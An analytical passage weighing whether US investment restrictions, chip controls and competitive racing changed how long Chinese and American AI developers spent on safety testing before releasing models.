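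Domestic rivals also push Chinese developers to hurry. Alibaba released a new model on the first day of the Lunar New Year in 2025, when most people in China were on holiday. Reuters saw the timing as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek.

More capable models can make companies more careless, because they raise the value of being first, or more careful, because they bring more dangers to test for and make accidents more alarming. Frequent releases also make testing times harder to compare. If a company goes from testing one model a year for six months to testing six models a year for two weeks each, its testing time per model falls by more than 90%, but its total testing time falls by about half, from 26 weeks to 12.

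Chip controls explain changes in Chinese developers' schedules better than lost investors do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Chinese chips. Scarce chips could also lead a developer to use less computing power for safety tests. Washington tightened the chip controls in December 2024, a month before the investment rule took effect, so timing alone could not show which of the two caused a change.

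DeepSeek's funding is further evidence against an investment effect. DeepSeek did more than any other Chinese company to hurry American developers, but a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded its growth, so it had no American venture investors to lose. Alibaba has many American shareholders, yet its safety grade in December 2025 was slightly lower than DeepSeek's. Two companies are far too few for a proper test, but the comparison does not support the idea that American shareholders make Chinese developers more careful.

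On the American side, lost ties could matter only if someone with influence over a developer had given up a stake in a Chinese rival. The closest known case is Sequoia Capital, a California venture firm that had invested in OpenAI. Its Chinese arm backed many technology startups, and in June 2023 Sequoia announced that it would separate from that arm by the end of March 2024. OpenAI ran its nine-day test of GPT-4o only weeks after that deadline.

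The timing is probably a coincidence, though it closely fits the restraint argument. Sequoia's stake in OpenAI was small and gave it no board seat, and the reported reason for the hurry was Google's conference. There is no sign that OpenAI's managers heard about any change the split made to Sequoia's views on safety.

At least one AI company has recently and publicly linked its stock market plans to safety. In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would postpone its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions," according to Basu, although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Altman seems to think new public shareholders would make caution harder. That concern is about investors who want growth and would apply whether or not they also owned shares in China.
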